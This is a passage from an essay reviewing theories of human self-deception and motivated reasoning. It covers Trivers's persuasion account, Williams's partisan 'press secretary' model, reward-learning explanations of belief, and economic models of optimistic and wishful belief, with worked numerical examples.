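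Trivers argues that the mind stores the true information outside consciousness. His main evidence is an experiment in which Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim played people recordings of voices and measured the electrical response of their skin, which is stronger when they hear their own voice. Some people denied that a recording was of their own voice while their skin responded as if it were. People started to deny their own voices after the researchers made them feel bad about themselves, and others started to claim other people's voices after being made to feel better. This is some evidence that a person can register a fact without acknowledging it. It is weaker evidence that doing so serves a social purpose, since the participants weren't trying to persuade anyone, and protecting their self-esteem would explain the result just as well.

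In Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, a report on research by Trivers and his colleagues, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued that the term self-deception is misleading because no part of a person deliberately fools another part. The social account doesn't require this kind of deception. The car seller may never have the gearbox inspected, in which case he has no knowledge to suppress. But he also has no accurate information to fall back on, so his false belief is likely to harm him more.

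### Do people who deceive themselves persuade better?

Soldà (2020) tested the links in this argument separately. Participants were more likely to overestimate their performance on a task if they expected to have to persuade others about it. When they could gather information about their performance, they searched in a way that brought them more flattering feedback. The extra confidence then made them more persuasive. The first result matters most for choosing between the accounts, because a high opinion of oneself is presumably pleasant whether or not one has to persuade anybody. Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, studied the same sequence in people they paid to argue a case.

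Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others* reports that observers overrated people who overestimated their own ability at a task and underrated people who underestimated it. Trivers would expect this, but the same evidence might have misled both the people and their observers. For example, a student who speaks fluently in class may seem cleverer than she is, both to herself and to others.

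Scientific American describes another study that compared social and private benefits directly. Von Hippel and his collaborators followed almost 1,000 Australian high school boys for two years. Boys who overrated their athletic ability became more popular over time. Overconfidence about athletics and intelligence did not predict better mental health, or better athletic or academic performance. These results count against the idea that people overrate themselves because it keeps them happy or motivated. But overconfidence about intelligence did not make the boys more popular. The researchers suggest that teenage boys may care less about intelligence than about sport, which is plausible, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result.

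Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015), in *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive*, compared personality scores with people's success at lying in a group game. They found that the best liars were not unusually self-deceptive. This is evidence against the view that a general tendency to self-deception makes people good liars. It is weaker evidence against Trivers, whose argument concerns people who believe the particular falsehood they are telling. Someone who knowingly lies in a game does not believe the lie, however prone she is to self-deception in general.

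Mercier doubts the theory on more practical grounds, because overconfidence may backfire in the long run. An employer might hire a candidate who overrates herself, then discover within a month that she is less able than she seemed. The theory works best when the audience can't easily check the claims later, or when the encounter ends before anyone checks them.

### Reasoning as a way of convincing others

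In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Mercier and the anthropologist Dan Sperber argue that people reason mainly to justify themselves and convince others, rather than to reach better conclusions on their own. This argumentative theory of reasoning would explain why people easily think of reasons for their own opinions but seldom look hard for objections. A speaker can leave the objections to her listeners, who have more incentive to find them. Mercier and Sperber think people are much more demanding when they evaluate someone else's arguments, because they need to avoid being misled. Reasoning that looks defective in one person can therefore work well in a discussion, where each side exposes weaknesses in the other's arguments.

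Their theory doesn't require anyone to believe a falsehood. A barrister can find excellent arguments for a client she thinks is guilty. Explaining biased belief as well as biased argument takes a further step, which Kunda's work suggests. Suppose there are five good points on each side of a question, and a woman preparing to defend her employer thinks of four in its favour and one against. If she forgets that she was looking for points in its favour, she will take four to one as a fair summary of the evidence. A barrister is less likely to make this mistake than someone defending her own conduct at dinner, because the barrister's job constantly reminds her that she is arguing for a client.

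The theory also implies that the bias should depend on whom people are talking to. Someone who has to defend a claim to people who disagree will hear the objections she missed. Among friends who share her view, each person adds arguments for it and has no reason to look for arguments against it, so discussion could make the group more confident without making it better informed.

### Partisans as press secretaries

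Williams combines these ideas to explain political belief. He compares a committed party supporter to a press secretary, whose job is to present events to suit an employer. Most citizens know little about politics and give unstable answers to policy questions, so his theory is mainly about the more engaged minority, who have stable opinions and whose beliefs match their party's more closely.

His explanation starts with coalitions, groups whose members cooperate to advance shared interests, often against a rival group. When someone identifies with a coalition, its successes and failures become partly their own, so they feel proud when it wins and angry when outsiders attack it. In many democracies, a few large parties become coalitions of coalitions by absorbing most of the other groups that people care about, such as churches and unions.

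Supporters whose interests have become aligned with a party's want it to win power and status, so they acquire advocacy goals. They want other people to think that its policies work, that its leaders behave well and that the other party deserves to lose. They will defend the party in conversation without being asked, much as they would defend themselves against an accusation.

The advocacy goal then biases what people believe. Williams bases this step on experiments in which people who had to argue for a randomly assigned side came to believe in it. He also compares party loyalty with ordinary self-serving bias, such as taking credit for successes and blaming failures on circumstances. If people unconsciously act as their own press secretaries, he sees no reason why they shouldn't do the same for their allies.

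Press secretaries rarely invent everything they say, because reporters would stop listening to them. They select facts, put them in a favourable context and dispute what they imply. Williams therefore expects partisans to accept facts they can't credibly deny and to be biased mostly in how they interpret them. A supporter could be badly biased while holding few beliefs that a fact-checker would mark as false.

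The comparison with self-serving bias does not easily explain why political advocacy would be worthwhile for an individual. A man who convinces his boss that he deserves a promotion gets the promotion, but he gains almost nothing by convincing one neighbour to vote for his party, for the same reason that Joshi's climate sceptic gains almost nothing from an accurate opinion. Williams can reply that these motives evolved in much smaller groups, where one persuasive member could make a real difference. He could also say that allies reward a good advocate with status, but then the reward would come from impressing allies rather than persuading opponents, and the theory would be much more like signalling.

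### Alliances instead of principles

David Pinsof, David Sears and Martie Haselton (2023) apply similar reasoning to whole political outlooks. In their alliance theory, people's political beliefs go together because they defend a particular set of allies, not because they follow from shared values. If a party unites churchgoers, oil workers and small shopkeepers, a shopkeeper who supports it may come to think that critics of the church are bigots and that oil spills are rare, although neither opinion has anything to do with running a shop. According to the theory, if the oil workers changed sides, he would begin to take oil spills more seriously.

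This would help explain why, in American politics, knowing what a partisan thinks about abortion helps predict what they think about climate change and the minimum wage, though these questions have no obvious logical connection. According to Williams, Pinsof and colleagues found that people defend the groups that support their party with what the researchers call "propagandistic biases". For example, partisans exaggerate how badly opponents have treated their side when this helps their case. The theory also predicts that people will be hypocritical, applying a principle only when it helps an ally. A voter might praise the independence of the courts when a ruling helps an ally, then complain about unelected judges when a ruling hurts one.

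People who listen to the same party leaders would also end up with matching sets of opinions, even if they wanted only the truth. The most informative cases are probably those in which a group changes sides before the leaders have told people what to think about it. If supporters quickly start to see merits in the new ally without that guidance, alliance theory explains this better than trust in leaders does.

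### What partisans do with unwelcome facts

The press secretary theory predicts that partisans will be biased toward beliefs that help justify their party's claim to power, and they do tend to judge the economy and crime in ways that reflect well on their own side. A party that promises protection from a threat also benefits when people think the threat is serious, so its supporters may come to hold frightening beliefs that a wish for comfort would not explain.

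When the evidence is too strong to deny, the bias should move from the facts to their interpretation. Williams's main example is research by the political scientist Martin Bisgaard, who found that when the economy was so bad that supporters of all parties acknowledged it, they disagreed about who was to blame. In other studies, partisans who agreed about the level of the stock market disagreed about whether it measures the health of the economy. Partisans who had to admit that their own leaders had behaved badly recalled worse behaviour by the other party's leaders, which let them defend their own as the lesser of two evils.

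Brian Gaines and colleagues (2007) studied Democratic and Republican voters during the Iraq war. According to Williams, the two groups came to agree about how many American soldiers had died and that nobody had found weapons of mass destruction. They disagreed about whether the number of deaths was high or low and why nobody had found the weapons, and their answers favoured their own party. For instance, a supporter of the war could suppose that Iraq had moved the weapons before the invasion, while an opponent could suppose there had never been any.

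These findings fit the press secretary theory well, but some of the disagreement about blame could arise without any directional goal. Suppose the chance of a recession is 10% under a competent government and 30% under an incompetent one. A supporter starts out 90% confident that the government is competent. After a recession, Bayes' rule lowers this to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.03), or 75%. An opponent who starts at 10% falls to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.27), or about 4%. Both accept that there is a recession and think less of the government, but the supporter still attributes the recession mainly to bad luck, while the opponent attributes it mainly to incompetence.

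A supporter whose confidence in the government did not fall at all, or who changed the standard for judging it after seeing the result, would be harder to explain. Researchers could check for such a change by asking people how much control a government has over the economy, both before and after the figures come out. A voter who said "a great deal" in a boom and "hardly any" in the following slump would be behaving much more like a press secretary. The answers about Iraq are also ambiguous because "high" has no fixed meaning. One voter may have compared the number of deaths with the number in Vietnam, and another with what the government had led people to expect. The answers alone don't show that voters chose their comparisons for convenience, the way a press secretary would.

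Williams also cites evidence that partisans pay more attention to politics when the news is good for their party, and that heavy coverage of an event often improves knowledge only among people who like the facts. He thinks partisans are collecting points to use in arguments, and he expects partisan media to specialise in supplying them, since most people have neither the time nor the skill to come up with their own. This plausibly explains why someone might read a newspaper they know is biased. But people also enjoy good news about their own side, so we can't tell from these habits whether they are preparing to argue or trying to feel better.

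### Persuading is different from signalling

A belief that signals loyalty well may be useless for persuasion. The resident at the public meeting could say that the worrying test used a badly calibrated instrument. An undecided neighbour might accept this, but it would be weak evidence of the resident's loyalty because anyone could believe it. She could instead say that the activists poisoned the river. That might delight her friends and prove that she is on their side, but it would probably put off everyone else at the meeting.

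People who need to win over outsiders should therefore prefer moderate claims that are easy to defend, and should abandon a claim once the audience can see that it is false. When people need to reassure suspicious allies instead, they should prefer claims that outsiders reject, and may hold on to them more firmly when outsiders attack. Williams treats this signalling as a separate motive from persuasion, but notes that one belief can serve both purposes. For example, a flattering account of the party's record may persuade a neighbour and please fellow members.

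A critic could complain that the social account is too easy to defend, because its defenders can explain sensible partisan beliefs by persuasion and absurd ones by signalling, so that no belief could count against it. Defenders can answer this by identifying the audience before choosing an explanation. Neither explanation would work if people held the most extreme version of a belief when they expected to address undecided strangers, and the most moderate version when they expected to address loyal allies.

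A more immediate problem is that partisans sometimes avoid information that conflicts with their beliefs, as Jeremy Frimer and colleagues (2017) found. A good advocate should want to know what the other side will say, which is why lawyers read the opposing brief. Williams admits that this avoidance fits awkwardly with his theory, though he thinks it is also a serious problem for anyone who explains partisan belief by the pursuit of accuracy alone.

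He offers three possible answers:

- Partisans may avoid the information in order to signal loyalty. A supporter seen reading the enemy's newspaper might look like a potential defector.
- They may prefer to get the other side's arguments from their own side, which presents them in a form that is easy to rebut.
- Avoidance may be a side effect of the feelings that usually guide partisans towards useful material. Someone who enjoys helpful arguments and dislikes damaging ones will generally collect good ammunition, but will also miss things that an advocate needs to know.

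Each answer suggests a different test. If avoidance is a signal, it should weaken when nobody can find out what a person reads. If partisans rely on their own side's summaries, they should know which arguments their opponents make but have trouble stating them in a form the opponents would accept. If avoidance comes from feelings, it should persist in private, and even in someone who is about to debate an opponent and would benefit from preparing. The explanation based on feelings seems the most natural, since disagreeable reading is unpleasant even in private. It also makes the wishful-thinking account right about something important, which is that pleasure and discomfort move the partisan at the time. The belief's usefulness in argument explains only why those feelings usually push the partisan toward it.

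### Is everyday irrationality social too?

Some contributors to LessWrong have extended this reasoning to ordinary life. People constantly negotiate over chores, credit and pay, and someone who sincerely overestimates their own contribution may get a better deal. If most irrationality is of this kind, a person who tries hard to overcome their biases is weakening their bargaining position. Accuracy would still help in physics or finance, where being right largely determines success, so the ideal would be to reason carefully in those fields and self-servingly in everyday negotiations. One objection is that other people notice who is reliable. A waiter who recommends the wine a guest will enjoy, instead of the most expensive one, may earn more in tips because guests trust him.

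*Irrationality is Socially Strategic*, which the LessWrong writer Valentine posted in February 2026, makes the broader claim that almost any personal problem that resists correction is part of the solution to some social problem. Valentine contrasts such problems with optical illusions, since a driver who learns that an illusion is distorting his view of the road will gladly correct for it. If people keep a problem that they say they want to fix, and can't explain why, Valentine infers that it must benefit them, almost always socially.

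One example is a woman whose boyfriend does what she wants more readily when she is upset, which gives her an incentive to be upset more often. Another is a person who keeps starting at the gym and giving up, and enjoys the camaraderie of each new attempt. Valentine advises people to keep their discoveries about themselves private at first, look for the social benefit of the problem, and then change their circumstances so they no longer need it. The gym-goer might exercise without telling anyone.

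Valentine concedes that there is no solid logical argument for treating nearly all such problems as social, and bases the claim on the difficulty of thinking of exceptions and on experience that the assumption works well in practice. This is weak support, because anyone who looks for a social benefit will usually find one. The gym-goer, for example, gets consolation from her friends if she gives up and admiration if she perseveres. Kunda's work on leading questions also suggests that people who ask themselves what they gain from a problem will tend to remember occasions when they gained something. Problems can also persist because of habit, fear or simple difficulty, so stubbornness alone doesn't show that a problem has a hidden benefit.

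A reader's response to the post raises a problem for self-deception theory too. Valentine suggests that a man approaching a woman may do better if he overestimates her interest in him. The reader estimated the chance of a reply to each message they sent on a dating site. Most messages got no reply, but keeping these records did not make the reader less confident. If people can act confidently while knowing the odds are poor, they don't need a false belief to get the social benefits of confidence.

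Several findings would count against this broad claim. One would be that people are just as biased about matters nobody else will ever hear about. Critics on the same forum point to the excuses people make to themselves for staying up late. Another would be that a bias stays the same when someone moves among people who reward the opposite belief. Valentine's advice about exercise could be tested in a simple trial. Researchers could recruit people who have repeatedly failed to keep up an exercise habit and tell a random half to keep their next attempt secret. If social benefits sustain the problem, secrecy should help. If secrecy made no difference to exercise or other stubborn problems, the general claim would be hard to defend. The press secretary theory could still hold, because it applies to people who have a side to defend and an audience to persuade.

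## How a socially useful belief comes to feel good

People can be drawn to a belief without calculating what it will do for their reputation. The resident who defends the chemical works may find it pleasant to think the water is safe and irritating to hear otherwise. Defenders of the social account have to explain how other people's reactions could produce those feelings. Their usual answer is reward learning, in which acts or thoughts become more likely when they are followed by better results than expected.

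### Learning from approval

Suppose the resident tells a friend that someone probably botched the worrying water test. Before she speaks, she has some expectation, perhaps an unconscious one, of how well the remark will go down. Call it V. The friend's reaction is worth r, and the difference between the two, r − V, is the prediction error. A standard learning rule moves the expectation part of the way towards the result:

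new V = V + α(r − V)

The learning rate, α, sets how far V moves. If V is 0.2, the friend's approval is worth 1 and α is 0.1, the new value is 0.2 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.28. It reaches about 0.35 after a second success and about 0.72 after the tenth. The steps get smaller because she increasingly expects the approval. If the friend had scowled, and the scowl were worth −1, the value would have fallen from 0.2 to 0.08. Approval makes her readier to repeat the remark, although the rule contains nothing about loyalty or truth.

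*Opinion Polarization by Learning from Social Feedback* (Banisch and Olbrich, 2017) models public opinion using this kind of learning. Each simulated person can express either of two opinions and keeps a private value for each. A neighbour's agreement raises the value of the opinion just expressed, and disagreement lowers it. If approval is worth 1, disapproval is worth −1 and 80% of a person's contacts share her view, the value of expressing it settles at around 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In a network of close-knit groups with some links between them, different groups can become firmly committed to opposite opinions, even though nobody in the model exchanges arguments or avoids people who disagree.

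But "conviction" in this model means confidence that others will approve, and a politician can be very confident of approval for a slogan he thinks is false. The model can explain motivated reasoning only if the learning extends to thoughts people keep to themselves.

### From actions to thoughts

In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, divides the brain roughly into parts that control behaviour, which learn from reward, and parts that work out what is there, which don't. If a man goes to a place full of lions and one mauls him, reward learning should make him less inclined to go back. But seeing a lion is unpleasant too, so if his visual system also learned from reward, it would learn not to recognise lions, and he would fail to avoid them and be eaten.

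Some actions are meant to find something out, such as turning one's head to see whether a yellowish blob is a lion, or checking one's finances. People who suspect they are behind on their taxes often put off checking. Alexander speculates that thinking about taxes depends partly on brain systems that learn from reward. It can't depend on them entirely, or people could train themselves to believe they had paid and keep believing it even after a letter from the tax office. But if even 5% of that thinking depended on these systems, people could learn not to look. Political thinking involves many similar choices, such as which sources to check and whether to make excuses for a policy that failed.

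Alexander's follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, collects readers' objections. Several thought that vision needs no special protection from reward, because a system that maximised its total reward would learn to see lions, since being frightened is much better than being eaten. On this view, people neglect their taxes because the penalty may be years away. They are often wrong about politics because the penalty for error is remote, while research means hours of dull reading and then a quarrel with their friends. Joshi makes the same argument, except that in his version people calculate the consequences rather than learn from them.

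Alexander replies with the example of an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day but never sells. Green arrows make him feel clever and red ones foolish, and no later event punishes him for misreading them. Yet he never starts to see red arrows as green. Alexander allows that reward might train vision only at the level of broad principles, so that changing how he sees one arrow would damage the rest of his sight. Still, the example is good evidence that reward doesn't simply change what people perceive. Reward could still affect what the investor believes, since he can also choose not to look.

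One commenter, who had trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments, suggested that a thought attracts attention according to the chance that it is right multiplied by its value if right. A thought with a 20% chance of being right and a value of 10 would score 2, so it would attract more attention than a thought with an 80% chance and a value of 2, which would score 1.6. This resembles Rigoli's unconscious wager, except that it determines what people attend to rather than what they believe. The commenter thought that value would dominate on abstract questions, where people get little clear feedback about their chances of being right.

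Another commenter explained that the habit of not looking might be useful in social life because how people treat us depends partly on what they think we know. Someone who avoids a neighbour's eye, for example, may escape a lecture. Ignorance rarely helps in dealing with the physical world, where refusing to look at a lion won't stop it from attacking.

### How attention can bias belief

Steven Byrnes gives a more precise account in *Valence & Beliefs* (2023). Valence is his term for how good or bad a thought seems. People tend to continue thoughts that seem good and drop thoughts that seem bad. In his model, beliefs change in response to a different signal, the error in predicting what the senses will report next. That is why nobody keeps opening an empty wallet in the hope of finding cash. But valence also affects what people read, whom they talk to and what they dwell on, and therefore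 which experiences shape their beliefs. A man who wanted to believe that socialists are violent couldn't do it by an act of will, but he could search for news stories about violent socialists, read the top fifty and avoid thinking about how he had chosen them. He would then come to believe it through ordinary learning.

Byrnes suggests that doubting a belief might seem bad to people because their friends might respect them less, because they dislike being confused and having to rethink the subject, or because they are proud of knowing about it. Whatever the reason, people learn from experience that thinking hard about a good opposing argument sometimes leads to doubt, so they may find such an argument unappealing even before reading it.

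Valence affects the search for ideas in a similar way. A man trying to open a coconut keeps the open coconut in mind as he thinks, and this pleasant thought encourages him to continue. A designer who asks how her own product might fail has to keep an embarrassing failure in mind, so she is inclined to stop at the first excuse. The resident would find it easy to think of ways the water test could have gone wrong, and tiring to think of ways the plant could have polluted the river. She would end up with more reasons to doubt the test than to blame the plant, without considering how either conclusion would affect her friendships. This could produce the biased memory searches that Kunda described.

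Byrnes recognises an exception. A parent whose child is late home may imagine one disaster after another, though the thoughts are unpleasant and the parent wants none of them to be true. Byrnes attributes this to involuntary attention. Anxiety, like an itch, limits what a person can think about, so when they drop one bad thought, another on the same subject replaces it. An activist might therefore dwell on poisoned water simply because she is frightened, even if her friends also admire her for it.

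Rewards can also favour accuracy. Most people don't deceive themselves about whether they have packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong. Byrnes advises people who want to be less biased to spend time with others who admire looking for one's own mistakes. If he is right, approval makes people less accurate or not depending on what their friends approve of.

Byrnes bases this on a general theory of how the brain learns, and the examples illustrate the theory but don't test it. One advantage of the theory is that it requires few specialized mechanisms. Alexander notes that Trivers explains why self-deception would be useful but not how the brain does it. Humans have only about 20,000 genes, most of which code for proteins with very basic jobs, so it would be hard for evolution to build in a new way of processing information. A brain that already learns from rewards would not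 need a new way, provided that approval is among the rewards. Byrnes proposes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that people have an innate drive to feel liked and admired.

### Evidence that approval works as a reward

Klucharev, Hytönen and colleagues (2009), in *Reinforcement learning signal predicts social conformity*, looked for signs of reward learning in the brain. Participants in a scanner rated the attractiveness of women's faces and then saw what they were told was the average rating from other people. When they rated the faces again, their ratings moved towards the group's. According to the review *The neuroscience of social conformity*, disagreement with the group increased activity in a brain area that processes conflict and reduced it in the nucleus accumbens, an area associated with the expectation of reward. A disappointing result has roughly this effect in models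 of reward learning. The larger the response, the more people conformed afterwards.

The psychologist Jamil Zaki and his colleagues ran a similar experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Following the Crowd*. Fourteen men rated 180 faces and saw ratings that supposedly came from several hundred other young men. Zaki concluded that people who conform are not lying to fit in, because "at a deep emotional level you really are changing your view". *In-group Social Conformity Updates the Neural Representation of Facial Attractiveness* (2023) reports a study that used recordings of the brain's electrical activity to separate public compliance from private change. Participants adjusted their ratings towards those of both their own group and an outside group. The researchers concluded that influence from people's own group also changed how the brain represented the faces.

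These studies suggest that a group can change people's private judgements as well as their public ones. But how attractive a face is depends on who is looking at it, so little prevents that judgement from changing. A person can come to find a face prettier without believing anything false, so the results don't show that approval can overcome evidence about a matter of fact, such as whether water is safe.

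The brain responses may also not reflect reward. Mauter and Liljeholm (2026) point out in *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity* that the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, also responds to novelty and to unpleasant things. They cite a 2021 study by Levorsen and colleagues that looked for a signal common to social and ordinary rewards and did not find one.

Their own two experiments, with 359 participants, tested the idea through behaviour. People gambled online in groups of three, all playing at the same time. In each round they chose between two abstract shapes, then saw what the others had chosen and what each shape paid. Both shapes' payoffs came from the same distribution, so the others' choices gave no useful information. The screen also showed a colour that depended on whether the participant had won and whether the others had agreed. If agreement is a reward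 as money is, people should come to like the colours that appear with it.

People conformed, in that they were more likely to stay with a losing shape if both of the others had also chosen it. But they did not come to prefer the colours associated with agreement, either in their ratings or when choosing between colours. Winning money made colours more pleasant to participants playing for themselves, but not to those playing for charity. A model in which people copy others while pursuing money fitted their choices better than one in which agreement is an additional reward. These results contrast with earlier work from the same laboratory, including *The Expression and Transfer of Valence Associated with Social Conformity* (2019), which treated agreement with a group as having value in itself.

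In the second experiment, participants preferred colours associated with winning only when the other two had made the opposite choice, which is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that agreement feels good. Mauter and Liljeholm suggest that people may enjoy being right, but enjoy it less when everyone else is right too. If so, the pleasure of recognising that a socially useful belief is false might compete with the appeal of holding it.

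If people conform mainly by copying, beliefs could spread through a group without approval making them pleasant. The resident might believe the water is safe because everyone around her does. That social influence wouldn't require a directional goal. However, the experiment is a poor guide to her case because its participants were strangers in groups of three who could not praise or shun one another. Mauter and Liljeholm accept that reward may matter more when people face ostracism or harassment.

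Social media lets researchers study how people respond to approval for what they actually say. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, studied 7,331 Twitter users and 12.7 million tweets, using software trained to recognise moral outrage. Users expressed more outrage on days after their outraged tweets got more likes and shares. The effect was small. A user who usually got 5 likes or shares per tweet and then got 10 for an outraged one would be expected to express 2–3% more outrage the next day.

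The researchers also compared each day's response with the average for the previous week, which gives a rough measure of prediction error. Better responses than usual predicted more outrage in both samples. Worse responses predicted less outrage in only one sample, perhaps because users notice likes more easily than their absence. They controlled for how much people tweeted and how many followers they had, but the study was observational, so it can't show that likes caused the change.

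To test causation, Brady and colleagues ran two experiments with 120 participants each on a simulated Twitter. Participants made 30 choices between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. When outraged tweets earned more likes, people chose them increasingly often. Those who had first scrolled through a feed full of outrage tended to choose outraged tweets from the start and relied less on likes. But the researchers had given participants an incentive to collect likes, so even someone who didn't care about strangers' approval could have learned to choose outraged tweets. The experiments therefore show that people can learn what an audience rewards, but not that they find its approval rewarding.

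*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* adds evidence from four large online datasets and an experiment in which changing the rate of social rewards changed how quickly people posted. These findings also concern behaviour. Brady and colleagues say explicitly that their conclusions are about expressing outrage, not feeling it, and they raise the possibility that social media separates the two. In a later field survey on Twitter, Brady, Luo and colleagues found that readers inferred more outrage from tweets than the writers reported having felt when they wrote them. The link between online rewards and reward processing in the brain is also unproven. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review from August 2026, calls it hypothetical.

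The evidence is strongest that approval changes what people express. Some evidence suggests that a group's opinion can change private tastes, though perhaps through imitation. None of these studies measured whether approval made someone privately believe a factual claim when the evidence was against it.

### Why the feeling doesn't identify its source

People usually get several rewards from a line of thought at once. Getting an answer right is satisfying on average, and so is reaching a conclusion that is comfortable or that friends share. When the resident considers the idea that the water test was faulty, she may notice only the combined pleasure, so she might not be able to tell by introspection how much of it came from relief and how much from her friends' approval.

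The social and wishful-thinking accounts therefore both predict that a favoured belief will feel good and that a challenge to it will feel bad. The social account predicts this whether the social benefit comes from signalling loyalty or from the advocacy that Williams describes. A challenge could be unpleasant even on the non-motivational account, because it is confusing and takes effort to think through. A study showing that partisans get upset when they read opposing arguments, or enjoy hearing that they were right, would not favour any of the three accounts.

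The accounts differ about whether she learned the feeling from her own relief or from other people's reactions, and so about what would change it. To test which is right, her friends' opinions would have to change while her reasons for wanting safe water stayed the same. Suppose the plant dismisses her friends and they begin to blame it for everything wrong with the town. She still drinks the water every day, so the belief should be as comforting as before, but her friends now disapprove when she defends the plant. If the learned value of defending it had reached 0.8 and each bad reaction is worth −1, then with a learning rate of 0.1 that value would fall below zero after six conversations.

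The change might be slower in practice. The learning rule applies only when she speaks and finds out how people respond. If she stops mentioning the water, she won't get the reactions that would lower the value of defending the plant, which may still seem attractive years later. She might also imagine the approval of friends who have moved away. Natural selection may also have made some kinds of loyalty pleasant in themselves, so the pleasure could outlast the approval. A feeling that persists for a while after the audience changes is therefore only weak evidence for the wishful-thinking account.

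The belief can also outlast the good feeling. By the time her friends change sides, the resident may have spent years reading articles that defend the plant and remembering the tests that went well. On Byrnes's account, she has learned from that one-sided material in the ordinary way, and losing her friends' approval doesn't erase what she learned. She could honestly say that she takes no pleasure in the belief and holds it because of the evidence. Giving her new reports on the water would reveal more, because we could see whether she still looks harder for flaws in those that say it is unsafe than in those that say it is safe.

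## The case that people believe what comforts them

Many people at risk of HIV or Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, refuse to be tested. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, note that the tests are free and accurate and that people can take them anonymously. Dread therefore explains the refusals better than fear of what others would think, since people who haven't been tested can go on hoping.

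The wishful-thinking account explains such cases well because it does not depend on an audience. But refusing a test does not show that a belief is biased, since a man may avoid the clinic and still estimate his risk accurately. Bénabou and Tirole describe two other ways people protect a hopeful belief. Someone may hear bad news but fail to take it in, and so never change his plans. Or he may create good news, as when a sick man pushes himself through exhausting activities to prove that nothing is wrong with him.

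### Wanting something and enjoying the belief in it

People use "wishful thinking" for two different claims: that wanting something to be true is enough to make a person more confident of it, and that people grow more confident because the belief is pleasant to hold. Suppose a man badly wants his old school to win two matches. He has all week to look forward to the first, but he hears of the second only a few seconds before he learns the score. He wants both wins equally, but he has time to enjoy expecting only the first. If wanting alone raises his confidence, he should be equally overconfident about both matches, but if the enjoyment raises it, he should be more overconfident about the first.

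Most formal work develops the second claim. Wanting something does not by itself bias belief in Rigoli's model or in the best-known economic model of wishful thinking.

### Why a little optimism is cheap

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, start from anticipatory utility, the pleasure or distress that people get now from what they expect later. Economists had long assumed that people care about the future when they make plans. Brunnermeier and Parker think it inconsistent to add that expecting a good future does nothing for anyone's present mood. They therefore measure well-being by how a person feels on average over time, including the time spent waiting. With one period of waiting and one of results, the formula is

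W = ½ Ê[u(c)] + ½ E[u(c)]

Here c is what the person ends up with and u(c) is the satisfaction it brings. Ê is the average according to the person's own beliefs, and E is the average according to the true probabilities. Optimism raises the first half of the formula, the pleasure of anticipation, but lowers the second half, how things turn out, because it leads to worse decisions. A woman can't enjoy the belief that she will soon be rich while saving as if she will be poor, because she acts on what she believes. Brunnermeier and Parker suppose that an unconscious process selects the beliefs that make W largest.

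An invented example shows why the best belief is usually a little too optimistic. A woman has a 40% chance of getting a job she has applied for. Each extra percentage point of confidence gives her 1 unit of pleasure while she waits, but also leads her to send one fewer application elsewhere. The first application she drops was barely worth sending, so she loses only 0.05 units. Later ones would have been more useful, so she loses 0.15 units by dropping the second, 0.95 by dropping the tenth and 1.05 by dropping the eleventh. Since the eleventh loss is larger than the 1 unit of pleasure she would gain, she is best off at 50% confidence, where she has gained 10 units of pleasure and lost 5 through bad decisions.

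The total loss is 0.05 × d², where d is the number of points by which she is overconfident. Doubling her optimism doubles the pleasure but quadruples the loss. With one point of optimism she gains twenty times what she loses, and with twenty points the two are equal. A little optimism does little harm because an accurate person already makes the best choice available, and small departures from a best choice lose little. The formula q = p + v/k describes this trade-off when v comes entirely from comfort.

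If people believe what comforts them, those who enjoy anticipation should be slightly optimistic even about things that matter to them, and more optimistic where mistakes do little harm. Brunnermeier and Parker suggest that people begin with a rosy view and examine it only when the stakes are high. For example, a researcher assumes that a paper will be easy to write until someone asks her to present it next week. They also point out that weather forecasters and oddsmakers, who have a lot to lose from bias, make very accurate predictions.

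The calculation leaves out disappointment. Suppose the job applicant, if she fails, feels 1 unit worse for every point by which she had raised her hopes. She has a 60% chance of failing, so each point of optimism now brings 0.6 units of disappointment on average, which reduces its net pleasure to 0.4. Her best bias falls from ten points to four. If disappointment hurts twice as much, she does best to expect slightly less than the evidence supports, as people do when they say they don't want to get their hopes up. The most comforting belief is therefore not always an optimistic one, and a defender of the account needs to know how a person weighs hope against disappointment before predicting the direction of their bias.

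In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, nobody can expect an impossible event, such as winning a lottery without a ticket. This gives people a reason to buy a ticket, because they can then overestimate their tiny chance and enjoy the thought of winning until the draw. The model therefore predicts that people who are careful with the rest of their money may still take bets that lose on average, if the bets offer a small chance of a very large prize.

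In the model, people can also disagree even when they have the same information and no groups to be loyal to. In one example, an asset has a 75% chance of doing well. At the price where supply meets demand, 78% of people put the chance at 82% and buy the asset, while the other 22% put it at 38% and bet against it. Nobody holds the accurate belief. Each person looks forward to winning their own bet, and both positions are equally enjoyable. So even if people disagree in ways that suit their positions, others may not be rewarding them for it.

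### Pleasant beliefs and useful beliefs

In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, a false belief can only make a person's decisions worse, and the pleasure it gives is the only compensation. Bénabou and Tirole think this leaves out half of the subject. They distinguish a belief's affective value, which is how it feels to hold it, from its functional value, which is how it helps the person achieve something.

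Their main example of functional value is self-control. A person may distort what they will believe tomorrow to help them resist temptation then, much as a parent tells a child that homework is always rewarded. Suppose an athlete wants a scholarship worth 300 units to her. A month of early training takes effort equivalent to losing 20 units and raises her chance of getting the scholarship by 10 percentage points, which is worth 30. She ought to train, but when the alarm goes off she gives future benefits only half their proper weight. The training then seems worth 15, so she stays in bed. If she mistakenly thinks it raises her chance by 15 points, it seems worth 22.5 even then, so she gets up and ends up 10 units better off. The same mistake would harm her if training raised her chance by only 5 points, because the benefit would be worth 15 units, less than the 20 she loses in effort.

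Bénabou and Tirole point out that a successful student may benefit from thinking that her past exams were easy and that she was lucky, since this makes her work for the next one. A person who wanted only to feel good would attribute those results to talent. Because the student's belief brings her neither comfort nor approval from others, this kind of case fits neither the wishful-thinking account nor the social account as they are usually stated.

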